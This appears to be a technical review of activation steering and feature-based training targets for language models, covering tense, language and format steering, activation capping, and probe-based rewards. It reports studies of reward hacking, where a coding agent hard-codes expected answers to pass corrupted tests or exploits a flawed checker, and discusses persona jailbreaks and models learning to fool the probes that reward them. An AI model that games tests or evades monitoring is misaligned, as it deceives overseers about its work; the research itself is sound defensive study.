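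In their main experiments, they steered the newest token at every step, beginning with the last token of the prompt. When they asked for any sentence, 94% of Llama's outputs and 96% of Qwen's were well formed and had the intended tense. For aspect, the figures were 66% for Llama and 51% for Qwen. Success was lower, between 18% and 73%, when the model had to copy or transform a given sentence. These results are for the best layer and strength in each case, so a developer who fixed the settings in advance should expect somewhat lower success rates.

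The steering also changed what the sentences were about. When steered toward the present tense, the model answered three differently worded requests for a sentence with one that began "I am a 25-year-old" each time.

Klerings and colleagues then varied the position of the steering. In the copying task, the examples repeated sentences word for word, so Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." In the transformation task, the examples changed past tense to present, so Llama had to change "It was snowing." to "It is snowing." In both tasks, they steered Llama toward the past tense.

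| Tokens steered | Copying | Transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Newest token at every step | It was a day… | It was a year… |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| Generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

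Steering worked in both tasks at only one position, the word "It" just before the verb. Steering at the verb is too late, as is steering at the wrong digit in the penicillin answer. Steering at every step also produced "was", but it continued after the choice of tense and changed the subject of the sentence.

Steering the last prompt token did not change the verb's tense, although the verb was only the second word of the answer. The first word was "It" in either tense, so steering did not change the text before the verb. If steering created a lasting internal state, that state was too weak to change the verb.

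This part of the study is small, with two tenses and three examples per task. It also differs from Prefix Steering in ways that could explain the disagreement. An intervention applied once may need to be stronger than a repeated one, as the formula for β suggests, and the examples in the prompt made the model more likely to use the other tense.

The two studies also computed their directions from different activations. Zhu and Zhu built their format direction from the last token of prompts with and without an instruction, so adding it at that token may have a similar effect to including the instruction. Klerings and colleagues pooled activations over whole sentences, which gives a direction for text that is already in the past tense. A model may carry an instruction forward until it becomes relevant, but carrying forward the tense of the current sentence would be less useful.

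### Steering only at paragraph breaks

If the right moment to steer recurs throughout a response, a developer can steer each time. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) did this to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, which often writes "Wait" or "Hmm" and rechecks work that is already correct. Most of these checks start a new paragraph, so the paragraph break just before a check is the last point where steering can prevent it.

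Vitenko built the direction with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds an activation from a description. At 35 points where the model was about to express self-doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict an ordinary next step, rebuilt an activation from each version, and averaged the differences to get the direction. During generation, the method adds this direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

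On all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, steering cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Telling the model to be concise cut tokens by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On competition problems, steering cut tokens by only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

An earlier test measured whether the effect changes over a long answer. It steered at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, or 3 to 5% of all tokens. Steering reduced the share of paragraphs that began with doubt from 41.8% to 0.4% among the sixth to tenth paragraphs, and from 46.8% to 0% among the 31st to 50th. A random vector of the same length, added at the same places, changed little.

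Dozens of pushes can work in the same answer without wearing off or visibly damaging the text. The result isn't evidence that one push lasts, because each break brought a new one.

Vitenko also ran part of the experiment that would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the internal state. This involved running the model over 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens), once with the steering and once without it. At tokens directly after a steered break, about 1% of the total, the steering changed the probability of the written token by a median factor of 793. For 99.1% of the other tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%.

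Once the steered text is written, then, the altered activations behind it hardly matter. This result compares the first two rows of the table of conditions, and it favors the view that the written text carries the steering effect. The remaining 0.9% is still about 22 tokens per answer, and a few of those could change the rest of the answer. The replay also doesn't include the third condition, in which a steered model continues unsteered text.

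Banning doubt words gives similar evidence. On 400 math problems, preventing the model from starting a paragraph with words such as "Wait" or "But" reduced token use by 24.8% and accuracy by 2.6 points. Steering at half strength reduced token use by 29.8% and accuracy by 1.6 points. So changing one word at each paragraph break achieves most of the token reduction from steering, although the ban is easier to get around, and in one solution the model kept checking its work in Chinese.

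Steering at only some of the breaks didn't help. Vitenko trained a probe to predict whether the next paragraph would begin a check that corrects a wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.84, but skipping the steering where it predicted a useful check did no better than skipping at random. Accuracy was 1 point lower, within the margin of error, and the saving fell from 29.5% to 20.1%. Only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt fixed a wrong answer, so most of the checks the probe preserved were probably unnecessary.

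### Choosing a feature at every token

A more ambitious approach lets a second network decide what to add at each token. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network that reads the current activation and picks one of about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features. The system adds that feature's direction at a fixed strength, and the model writes its next token. The small network is rewarded based only on the finished output, for example when the answer is correct, so it has to learn which of its choices led to the reward.

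| Test (Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters) | Unsteered | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.1% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous questions about social bias | 60.2% | 65.9% |
| GSM8K | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 41.5% | 49.1% |

Most of the gain on MMLU comes from fixing the format of the answers. When Cho and colleagues restricted the unsteered model to answering A, B, C or D, it scored 55.19%, compared with 55.55% for the steered model in a matched run.

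The exam and bias questions also have one-token answers, so they can show that the network picks a useful feature for a question, but not that changing the feature from token to token helps. GSM8K and HarmBench have longer answers, but their results are weak evidence that it helps. The GSM8K score improved by only a point. On HarmBench, always adding the feature that was already most active gave 48.0%, and adding random features gave 45.4%. The unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs.

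Steering at several layers raised the HarmBench score to 87.1%, a far larger gain than any way of choosing features at a single layer produced. Cho and colleagues kept the single-layer version as their main method because it leaves a clear record of which feature the network added at each token. Researchers can use that record to find the token where a different choice changes the answer, which may be the better use for the method.

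All three rules tested for adjusting the steering strength from token to token cut accuracy on GSM8K to about 41%, from 55.7% with a fixed strength. The network had learned its choices for one strength, so changing the strength afterwards disrupted them.

### Letting the prompt choose the vector

Other methods make one decision from the prompt and apply the result everywhere. In *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whether to steer and which vector to use both depend on a single summary of the prompt, h, which is either the last token's activation or the average activation over all prompt tokens.

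To decide whether to steer, the method compares h with readings from training prompts that needed intervention, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training. If μ is the average of those readings and the columns of V are the main directions in which they vary, the score is

s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖².

The score is the share of the prompt's squared deviation from the average that lies along those directions. If the deviation is (4, 3) and V contains only the first axis, the score is 16/25, or 0.64. Prompts that score above a threshold get the full strength, and the strength falls quickly below it. If 5% of the training prompts score below the threshold and the decay exponent is 2, a prompt that outscores only 1% of the training prompts gets (1/5)², or 4%, of the full strength.

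The score ignores the size of the deviation, since multiplying h − μ by 100 leaves s unchanged. A harmless prompt quite unlike the training examples could therefore score highly if it differs from them in the right directions. A developer who has examples of harmless prompts can train the gate on those too.

The second part builds the vector from the differences between good and bad responses to the training prompts. Weng and colleagues sort these differences into clusters and use the center of each cluster as a prototype. The method mixes the prototypes according to the prompt's reading and adjusts the result with a small learned correction. It then adds λ·g·v at all tokens, where g is the gate and v is the mixed vector. Weng and colleagues report a 7.6% improvement with Llama-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

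Such a method is selective about prompts but not about tokens. If h is an average, one dangerous sentence in a long prompt can be diluted too much to open the gate. Like the persona-vector forecast, the decision also can't depend on anything that first appears in the response.

A vector chosen for each prompt still needs a strength. Gao and colleagues tested whether prompts that need similar changes also respond to steering at similar strengths. For each prompt and concept, they measured the difference between the activations with and without an instruction to express the concept, and recorded the strength at which the concept first appeared in the output. Across pairs of prompts, the similarity of these activation differences had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the gap between the two strengths. One fixed strength λ will therefore be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others,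 even when the direction suits them equally well.

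## Limits on each token and targets for the whole response

Steering at a fixed strength changes the activations by the same amount at every token, even where the behavior is already strong enough. A limit changes an activation only as much as needed to meet a requirement. Developers can apply a limit at every token while the model runs, or train the model to meet a target for each claim or for its responses as a whole. The more text a target covers, the more easily the model can meet it overall while missing it in places.

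### A floor under every token

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, wanted to keep models from drifting out of their usual helpful persona. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as pirate or consultant, and averaged the activations over each response. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for answers in which it fully adopted a role. Like a persona vector, it is a difference between means of response averages.

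*Activation capping* applies this direction to single tokens:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 2, a token with a projection (h·v) of 5 stays as it is, and a token at −1 moves up to 2. Adding 3v to both tokens would also fix the second one, but it would push the first to 8 for no reason. Despite its name, this cap is a floor, because higher values are more Assistant-like.

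Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in eight neighboring layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixteen of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, perhaps because later layers can rebuild what a cap in an earlier layer removed.

Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. But the prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the uncapped models, so a 60% cut still leaves a success rate of 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also picked the layers and threshold using these same tests, so capping could work somewhat less well on new prompts.

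They replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. In one, a user was withdrawing from other people, and the uncapped Qwen model promised to be with the user forever. The capped model was still supportive but suggested contact with others.

The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. A floor on this axis therefore restrains harmless characters along with dangerous ones.

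### Choosing the threshold

How often capping acts depends on the threshold. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses, and they report that the average Assistant response falls at about the same point. If so, roughly half of ordinary responses would start below that floor.

The percentile is puzzling because Assistant responses, which are near the high end of the axis, should be well above the 25th percentile of a collection made up mostly of other personas. The numbers would fit if the percentiles were counted down from the Assistant end, but then the floor would raise about three-quarters of the collection instead of a quarter. The 912,000 values also seem to be one per response, so the threshold would come from response averages but apply to single tokens, which vary more.

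A threshold may not carry over to other kinds of text either. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the same Qwen model's normal responses in 31 languages. Only English had an average projection above the threshold, which was set on English. The cap would therefore change normal behavior in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues didn't run the capped model, so it's unclear whether the change would make those answers better or worse.

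The same operation can serve as a ceiling. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used one on a 27-billion-parameter coding agent. They gave it problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The ceiling is

h ← h − v · max(h·v − τ, 0),

where v now points toward cheating. They applied it at one layer to every token of the model's reasoning. Cheating fell from 27% to 3% or lower, with no significant change in how many ordinary problems the model solved.

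They suggest that brief spikes along this direction predict cheating better than a high average over a window of tokens does. If that's right, a ceiling suits the problem because it acts on the spike itself. But the best result came from adding a vector optimized for the purpose at every reasoning token. This eliminated cheating in the test, and the model solved 82% of ordinary problems, up from 75%, so preserving ability evidently didn't require leaving most tokens alone here. Putting a list of principles against cheating in the prompt also reduced the cheating rate to 2%, although Meek and colleagues expect prompts to work less well in very long sessions.

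A developer can also train a model to stay within a limit. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a minimum cosine similarity between an activation and a direction for coherent English. It applies this minimum through a penalty during training and a cap at test time. The cap guarantees that every token meets the minimum at the capped layer, while the penalty only makes violations less likely.

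### Matching the average response

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for text the model writes itself. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each token of a reference answer, given the correct preceding text. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. The paper's method, *energy-based fine-tuning*, has the model write completions and compares their features with those of the reference.

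A frozen copy of the original model supplies the features. It reads a prompt and a completion y, and the feature vector φ(y) joins its last-token activations from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, each scaled to length 1. Let m be the average of φ over the completions the model might write for a prompt, and μ the average over reference completions. The *feature-matching loss*, averaged over prompts, is

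L = ‖m − μ‖².

Most datasets have only one reference completion per prompt, so μ is unknown. But for any fixed m, the average of ‖m − φ(y)‖² over references equals ‖m − μ‖² plus the spread of the references around μ, which doesn't depend on the model being trained. Training on one reference at a time therefore gives, on average, the same gradient as training on ‖m − μ‖² directly.

To get a reward, expand the square:

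‖m − φ(y)‖² = ‖m‖² − 2m·φ(y) + ‖φ(y)‖².

Since m is the sum of φ(ŷ) over all completions ŷ, weighted by their probabilities, making one completion slightly more likely changes the loss at a rate of 2φ(ŷ)·m − 2φ(ŷ)·φ(y). The reward is the negative of this:

r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ)·m.

The first part, the *alignment term*, rewards a completion for resembling the reference. The second, the *diversity term*, penalizes it for resembling what the model already tends to write. Training uses the average features of the other sampled completions in place of m. Reinforcement learning then makes completions with above-average rewards more likely.

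Suppose the features have two coordinates, the reference is at (0.6, 0.8), and the model can write completion A at (1, 0) or completion B at (0, 1). The table gives the rewards for different pairs of samples.

| Sampled pair | Alignment term | Diversity term | Reward | Loss for the pair's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1.2 and 1.6 | 0 and 0 | 1.2 and 1.6 | 0.10 |
| B and B | 1.6 each | 2 each | −0.4 each | 0.40 |
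| Two copies of the reference | 2 each | 2 each | 0 each | 0 |

When the model samples one of each, B has the higher reward, so training makes it more likely. If A and B are the only options, this continues until the model writes B 60% of the time. The average is then (0.4, 0.6), both completions have an expected reward of 0.4, and the loss is 0.08. Always writing B, the completion closer to the reference, would give a loss of 0.40. The mixture therefore has a lower loss than the better completion alone, even though neither completion is a close match.

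Unlike in this example, Jelassi and colleagues first *whiten* the features in their main experiments, rescaling them so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. They sample only four completions at a time and prove that whitening makes the feature vectors of such a small set perpendicular unless two are identical. The diversity term is then zero for four different completions, 1.33 for one that appears twice and 2 if all four are the same. In practice, the term discourages exact repetition but not similar answers.

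### Results on code and translation

In their main coding experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 programming questions with answers. The model wrote eight-token completions starting from every eighth position in each training text. The "whole response" in training was therefore a fragment of about one line of code, although its features also reflected the text before it.

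They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on verified answers, which rewards code that passes its tests. The accuracy figures seem to be averages over three coding benchmarks. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks its most likely next token.

| Method | Greedy accuracy | At least one of 16 attempts correct | Prediction loss on reference text |
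| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.484 | 0.715 | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.483 | 0.728 | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning on verified answers | 0.535 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.548 | 0.771 | 0.207 |

The gain over supervised fine-tuning is substantial, but supervised fine-tuning was a weak baseline here because it didn't improve greedy accuracy at all. The lead over reinforcement learning is too small to mean much. Each row gives a method's best results, and on single sampled attempts both methods score 0.510. When both start from a model that has had some supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning scores higher on that measure, at 0.529 to 0.508.

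More usefully, energy-based fine-tuning doesn't need tests or any other way of checking answers. On raw code without tests, it reached a greedy accuracy of 0.548, compared with 0.504 for supervised fine-tuning. On translation its lead was narrower, 0.725 to 0.717 on a standard quality score. However, one pass through the coding data took about 36 hours with an unoptimized implementation, compared with half an hour for supervised fine-tuning.

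The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. Training also improved feature matching on completions much longer than eight tokens. But all the tests were on code and translation, and nobody has shown that the method can make a model more honest or better at refusing dangerous requests. To train for either behavior, a developer would need reference answers that show it and features that capture it.

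### Why mean pooling did worse

Jelassi and colleagues also tried averaging each layer's activations over tokens instead of reading the last token. This and removing whitening were the two most damaging changes they tested. Giving the feature network random weights hurt results only modestly, and replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference.

They don't explain why pooling hurt, so what follows is conjecture. The last token can draw on the entire completion, whereas an average includes activations from before the completion was finished. To continue code, the model also has to track open brackets and indentation. The last activation probably reflects the final state of these, and averaging would blur it with earlier states.

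Another possible cause is that the average includes the prompt, which would dilute the differences between completions. With a 500-token prompt and an eight-token completion, 98% of the averaged activations come from the prompt and are identical for every sample. But whitening magnifies small differences between samples, which should undo much of the dilution, so I doubt the prompt is the main cause.

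The result may also depend on length. Eight tokens are few enough for the last activation to retain most of the relevant information, but on factual answers of about 740 tokens, last-token probes did much worse than mean-pooled ones. Training under both rules with completions of 8, 64 and 512 tokens, and averaging only over the completion, would show whether the last token's advantage shrinks or reverses as completions get longer.

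### A reward for each claim

A response-level target gives no special attention to a single false statement. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, rewarded a model for how it handled individual claims. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts that call for long factual answers, using probes in four roles:

1. A localization probe finds where each checkable claim begins and ends.
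2. A classification probe estimates whether the claim is false. If its score is high enough, the model has to maintain, retract or correct the claim in a separate context.
3. A retraction probe scores retractions.
4. A correction probe scores corrections.

The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The reward multiplies the retraction or correction score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so an unreadable correction gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly. Scoring the first 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini directly.

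The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it wrote 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, about half as much.

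The model didn't improve by saying less, since its answers still contained about 63 checkable claims each when no corrections were inserted. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less.

A reward for each claim can only act on the claims the probes find. At test time, the probes caught 56% of false claims, and the model failed to fix or properly retract 42% of those. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any systematic mistakes in its labels could affect both the training and the results.

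### Whether the probe still works after training

Training a model against a probe can teach it to fool the probe. The model might change its activations so that a bad correction looks like a good one, or it might find wording that raises the score without fixing the error. Prasad and colleagues prevented the first by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could affect its reward only through that text.

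The wording could still have caused the probes to err, but Gemini's grades suggest that it mostly didn't. During training, the model successfully fixed or retracted a growing share of claims, and its ordinary answers became more accurate.

The researchers then checked whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 candidate corrections, once with activations from the frozen model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates were essentially the same, so a developer can run one model instead of two.

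This result is weaker evidence about whether a model would learn to evade the probes. The comparison used a single training run, and choosing the best of 32 candidates tests only how the probes rank them, not whether a fixed threshold would still work. More importantly, the model was never rewarded based on its own activations, so it had no direct incentive to disguise them. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that evasion might become easier with further optimization.

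### What a target on an average permits

Suppose a developer requires a response to have an average politeness score of at least 1, and token scores range from −8 to 2. A 100-token response can meet this target with ten tokens at −8 and ninety at 2. If the offending tokens score L, the others score M and the target is τ, the share of tokens that can offend is

f = (M − τ) / (M − L).

Here f is one tenth, so a 1,000-token response could contain a hundred openly rude tokens and still pass.

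Padding can also bring a response up to a target average. If ten tokens score −8 for politeness and forty score 2, the average is 0, which misses a target of at least 1. Adding fifty more tokens that score 2 raises the average to 1 without removing any insults. A floor of 1 at every token rules out both responses and guarantees an average of at least 1. However, the floor also applies to digits, code and quotations, where a politeness score may mean very little.

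Training can make this problem worse. A penalty on the average pushes all n token scores up equally, whether or not they are below the floor, and the model may improve whichever tokens are easiest to change. Penalizing each token's shortfall instead pushes up only the scores below the floor.

Energy-based fine-tuning averages over completions instead of tokens, so it permits a different failure. Very different sets of completions can have the same average. If programmers always change 10 tokens to fix a certain kind of bug, a model that changes 5 tokens half the time and 15 the other half matches their average, although none of its fixes is the right size.

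The difference would show up if the squared edit size were averaged as well, as it did for the rude replies. Jelassi and colleagues point out that if the features are rich enough, matching their averages means matching the entire distribution of completions. They hypothesize that the activations they use are close to rich enough, but a model's activations may not reflect every difference a developer cares about.

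Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid relying on averages by training a second model, a *discriminator*, to tell human outputs from the first model's. The reward is

r = correct × D,

where "correct" is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. In the bug-fixing example, the discriminator could learn that humans never make edits of 5 or 15 tokens, and both would then earn almost nothing.

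In experiments, this raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the distribution of edit sizes close to the human one. Models trained with reinforcement learning on test results alone tended to rewrite the code from scratch. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, whereas models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit the flaw. The discriminator still judges each output as a whole, though, so a small fault can get through if both the discriminator and the automatic check miss it.

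An average is the right target when the requirement is about a mixture. Prasad and colleagues wanted their model to learn both corrections and retractions. Retractions are easier, so they added a constraint that pushed the overall ratio of corrections to retractions toward 60 to 40. No single claim can be 60% corrected, so this requirement only makes sense across many claims. The model can still retract a claim it could have corrected, as long as it corrects enough of the others.

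## Output language and format

A target on an average is safest when the behavior looks the same all the way through a response. Three tests help to identify such global behaviors:

1. *Coverage:* almost any part of the response shows the behavior.
2. *Persistence:* a brief intervention near the start sets the behavior for the rest.
3. *Visibility:* a violation is either rare or large enough to show in an average.

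Output language comes closest to passing all three tests of coverage, persistence and visibility, though a behavior can pass one and fail another. Coverage makes a pooled feature good for measuring a behavior, persistence makes the behavior easy to steer, and visibility determines whether a good average means the response is acceptable.

### Steering toward a language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. For every target language, the model has to answer all 2,240 questions in that language, whatever language the question is in. The score is the harmonic mean

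S = 2FR / (F + R),

where F is the share of answers in the target language and R is their average relevance, as rated by another language model. Fluent Danish that ignores the question scores near zero, and so does a good answer in the wrong language.

The two best methods both start from 10 million tokens of ordinary text per language. One adds the difference of means between the target and source languages. The other finds *neurons*, the individual units inside a layer, that are active mostly in one language or a few. It then sets the target language's neurons to values typical of that language and switches off the neurons of other languages. The table gives scores out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

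| Method | All languages | Russian | English | Georgian | Tibetan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 97.0 | 95.9 | 32.9 | 8.5 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 27.4 | 7.6 |
| Written instruction in English | 67.7 | 57.4 | 7.1 | 80.3 | 33.5 |
| Written instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 69.2 | 7.1 | 67.9 | 38.2 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 48.6 | 82.5 | 95.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
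| Difference of means on sparse-autoencoder features | 42.3 | 67.6 | 51.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 56.8 | 51.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Principal components | 15.1 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 6.7 |

The difference of means scores above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages. Written instructions beat it for Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak, Swahili and Tibetan. The model can evidently write Georgian when instructed to, so its low steering score for Georgian is due more to a poor direction or a badly chosen strength than to a lack of ability.

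The overall comparison probably favors steering, because each steering method appears at its best layer and strength, while the prompts had no such tuning. The score of 7.1 for English is also suspicious. If every answer was relevant, it means only about 3.7% of the answers were in English, and 3.1% of the questions were already in English. The prompt may have been badly assembled, since the model almost never followed "Respond in English".

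The evidence for coverage is stronger. From layer 14 on, linear probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy, so language is the kind of steady signal that temporal sparse autoencoders favor. But steering with the weights of such probes worked much worse than steering with the difference of means, another case where accurate detection didn't lead to effective steering.

### One token can change the language

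Models sometimes answer in a language the user didn't want, which researchers call *language confusion*. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) tests how much language confusion depends on the *confusion point*, the first token in the wrong language. The experiment replaced that one token in Llama 3 8B's output with the token a multilingual version of the model would have written.

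Averaged over 15 languages, the share of responses with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so one token fixed about half of the failures. The effect was largest for Italian (34% to 86%) and much smaller for Turkish (33% to 50%). The multilingual version reached 96.8%.

The original model's errors usually affected nearly the whole response. Of its responses, 63.5% failed, and 60.1% of its lines were in the wrong language. If the responses had similar numbers of lines, about 95% of the lines in the failed ones were in the wrong language, so the model usually switched at or near the start and didn't switch back.

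Zhu and Zhu leave open whether early steering lasts through an internal state or through the text it produces. Nie and colleagues changed only the text, and this was often enough to steer the output language.

The model still has to choose a language at each token. In the middle layers, English words rank highest among the likely next tokens, even when the model goes on to answer in the correct language. In those correct cases, words in the target language rank above English in the last few layers. Just before a confusion point, where the model switches to the wrong language, English stays highest through the final layer. Nie and colleagues reduced confusion substantially by editing 100 neurons in those late layers.

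### Wrong words, lines and responses

Language confusion can affect only part of a response. *OLA* (2026) describes answers to prompts that mix Korean and English. Some start in the right language and switch mid-sentence, occasionally to Chinese or to Cyrillic script, though the meaning continues across the switch. Others change language within a word while keeping its pronunciation.

The number of these errors a developer finds depends on whether they check whole responses, lines or tokens. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had Llama 3 8B summarize articles in eight languages. They ran a language detector on whole responses and on single lines. For tokens, they checked only whether the characters belonged to the right script. These are the error rates when the prompt named the language explicitly.

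| Language | Tokens | Lines | Whole responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 1.67% | 8.59% | 0.40% |
| Thai | 3.67% | 9.80% | 2.30% |
| Japanese | 10.15% | 9.29% | 4.16% |
| Korean | 16.72% | 30.79% | 27.27% |
| French | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.20% |

In Hindi, the whole-response check flagged one of 250 summaries, even though nearly 9% of the lines in an average summary were in another language. Those lines were probably short, since they contained so few of the tokens, and could have been English sentences introducing the summaries. In Korean, the model often wrote the whole summary in the wrong language, and any of the three checks would have revealed the problem.

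A token-level check can miss errors that a whole-response check catches. When the prompt didn't name the language, 40.6% of the French summaries were in the wrong language, but the token check flagged only 0.24% of tokens because French and English share an alphabet. Identifying the language of single words is hard in general. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), language models reach an F1 of only 79 to 86 at finding words where a text changes language.

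Ukarapol and colleagues reduced language confusion by adding a constant α to the model's score for every token in the target script at each generation step. This multiplies the odds of the target script by e^α and leaves the relative probabilities within that script unchanged. For Hindi, the error rates fell to 0.23% of tokens, 0.74% of lines and 0.10% of responses, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed. Korean improved too, but about a tenth of its summaries were still in the wrong language.

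A fixed boost can also suppress words that belong in another script, such as a company's name. The adaptive version therefore applies a boost only when the best token in the target script and the best token outside it have similar probabilities. A foreign name stays unchanged if the model gives it a much higher probability than any token in the target script.

### When foreign words are correct

In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and found that the share of responses that passed depended heavily on whether English words counted as errors. On a test with questions and answers in the same language, 99.97% of words and 96.12% of responses passed when English words didn't count as errors. When they did count, only 83.48% of responses passed, even though 99.65% of words were still correct.

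Many of those words were probably legitimate. English often appears in abbreviations, technical terms and section headings, and Choo and colleagues argue that it can make a text more precise. An average can't distinguish these uses from drift, because 25 English tokens in a Spanish answer change it by the same amount whether they are scattered product names or the last few sentences. A short window separates these two cases, but a long English quotation fills the window just as drift does, so a detector also needs to recognize quotations.

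To train models to avoid language confusion, Choo and colleagues take the model's 16 most likely next tokens at the confusion point. They generate three more tokens after each candidate to see whether it leads to the wrong language. Training then lowers the probability of the candidates that do and raises that of the others, in proportion to their original probabilities.

| Training method | Responses without confusion | Average accuracy on other tasks |
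| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% |
| Fine-tuning on whole responses | 99.14% | 50.71% |
| Preferences between whole responses (DPO) | 98.31% | 55.94% |
| Training at the confusion point | 99.19% | 58.08% |

Fine-tuning on whole responses fixed the language almost as well but did far more damage elsewhere, though some of that damage may come from the quality of the training answers. The comparison still favors correcting language errors where they occur, which Choo and colleagues say works because the errors have clear boundaries. When they trained the models to avoid English altogether, even the confusion-point method lowered accuracy by about two points.

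### Whole and local formats

Some format requirements apply at every token, such as writing only in lower case. Others depend on one place, such as the opening word or a closing sentence. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested both kinds. Their direction u is a difference of means, scaled to length 1, between the last-token activations of prompts with and without an instruction. While the model runs, they replace each activation at one layer with

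h + (z − h·u) u,

where z is the average of h·u over prompts that contain the instruction. Every token then has a projection of exactly z, whereas a floor would leave tokens above z alone.

Steering raised the share of responses that met the format requirement from about 10% to about 30% across four models when the prompt didn't mention the format. When the prompt included the instruction, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped only two of them.

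Results differ widely between requirements, which the averages don't show. For each requirement, Stolfo and colleagues looked for a layer where steering beat the unsteered model, and skipped steering if they found none. The table shows how many models had such a layer when the prompt contained no instruction.

| Requirement | Models with a useful layer (of 4) |
| --- | --- |
| All capitals, all lower case, or no commas | 4 |
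| Bullet points, highlighted passages, or some words in capitals | 4 |
| Quotation marks around the whole response | 3 |
| JSON, a common data format | 1 |
| A title in double angle brackets | 1 |
| Several labeled sections | 0 |
| A given closing sentence | 0 |
| One of three fixed answers | 0 |

These choices rest on only eight examples per requirement, so the counts are rough. But steering seems to work best when the model can meet the requirement in the same way at many tokens, and lower case is the clearest example. A closing sentence differs from prompt to prompt, so an average over prompts can't specify which sentence to write. For titles and fixed answers, steering sometimes made the model repeat symbols such as "<<<".

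For JSON, Stolfo and colleagues found no useful layer in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model when the prompt lacked an instruction, but Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the same model to 97.56% accuracy with a difference of means. However, every output began with the word "fastjson", which a JSON parser would reject, so the accuracy figure probably depends on how the checker treated that word.

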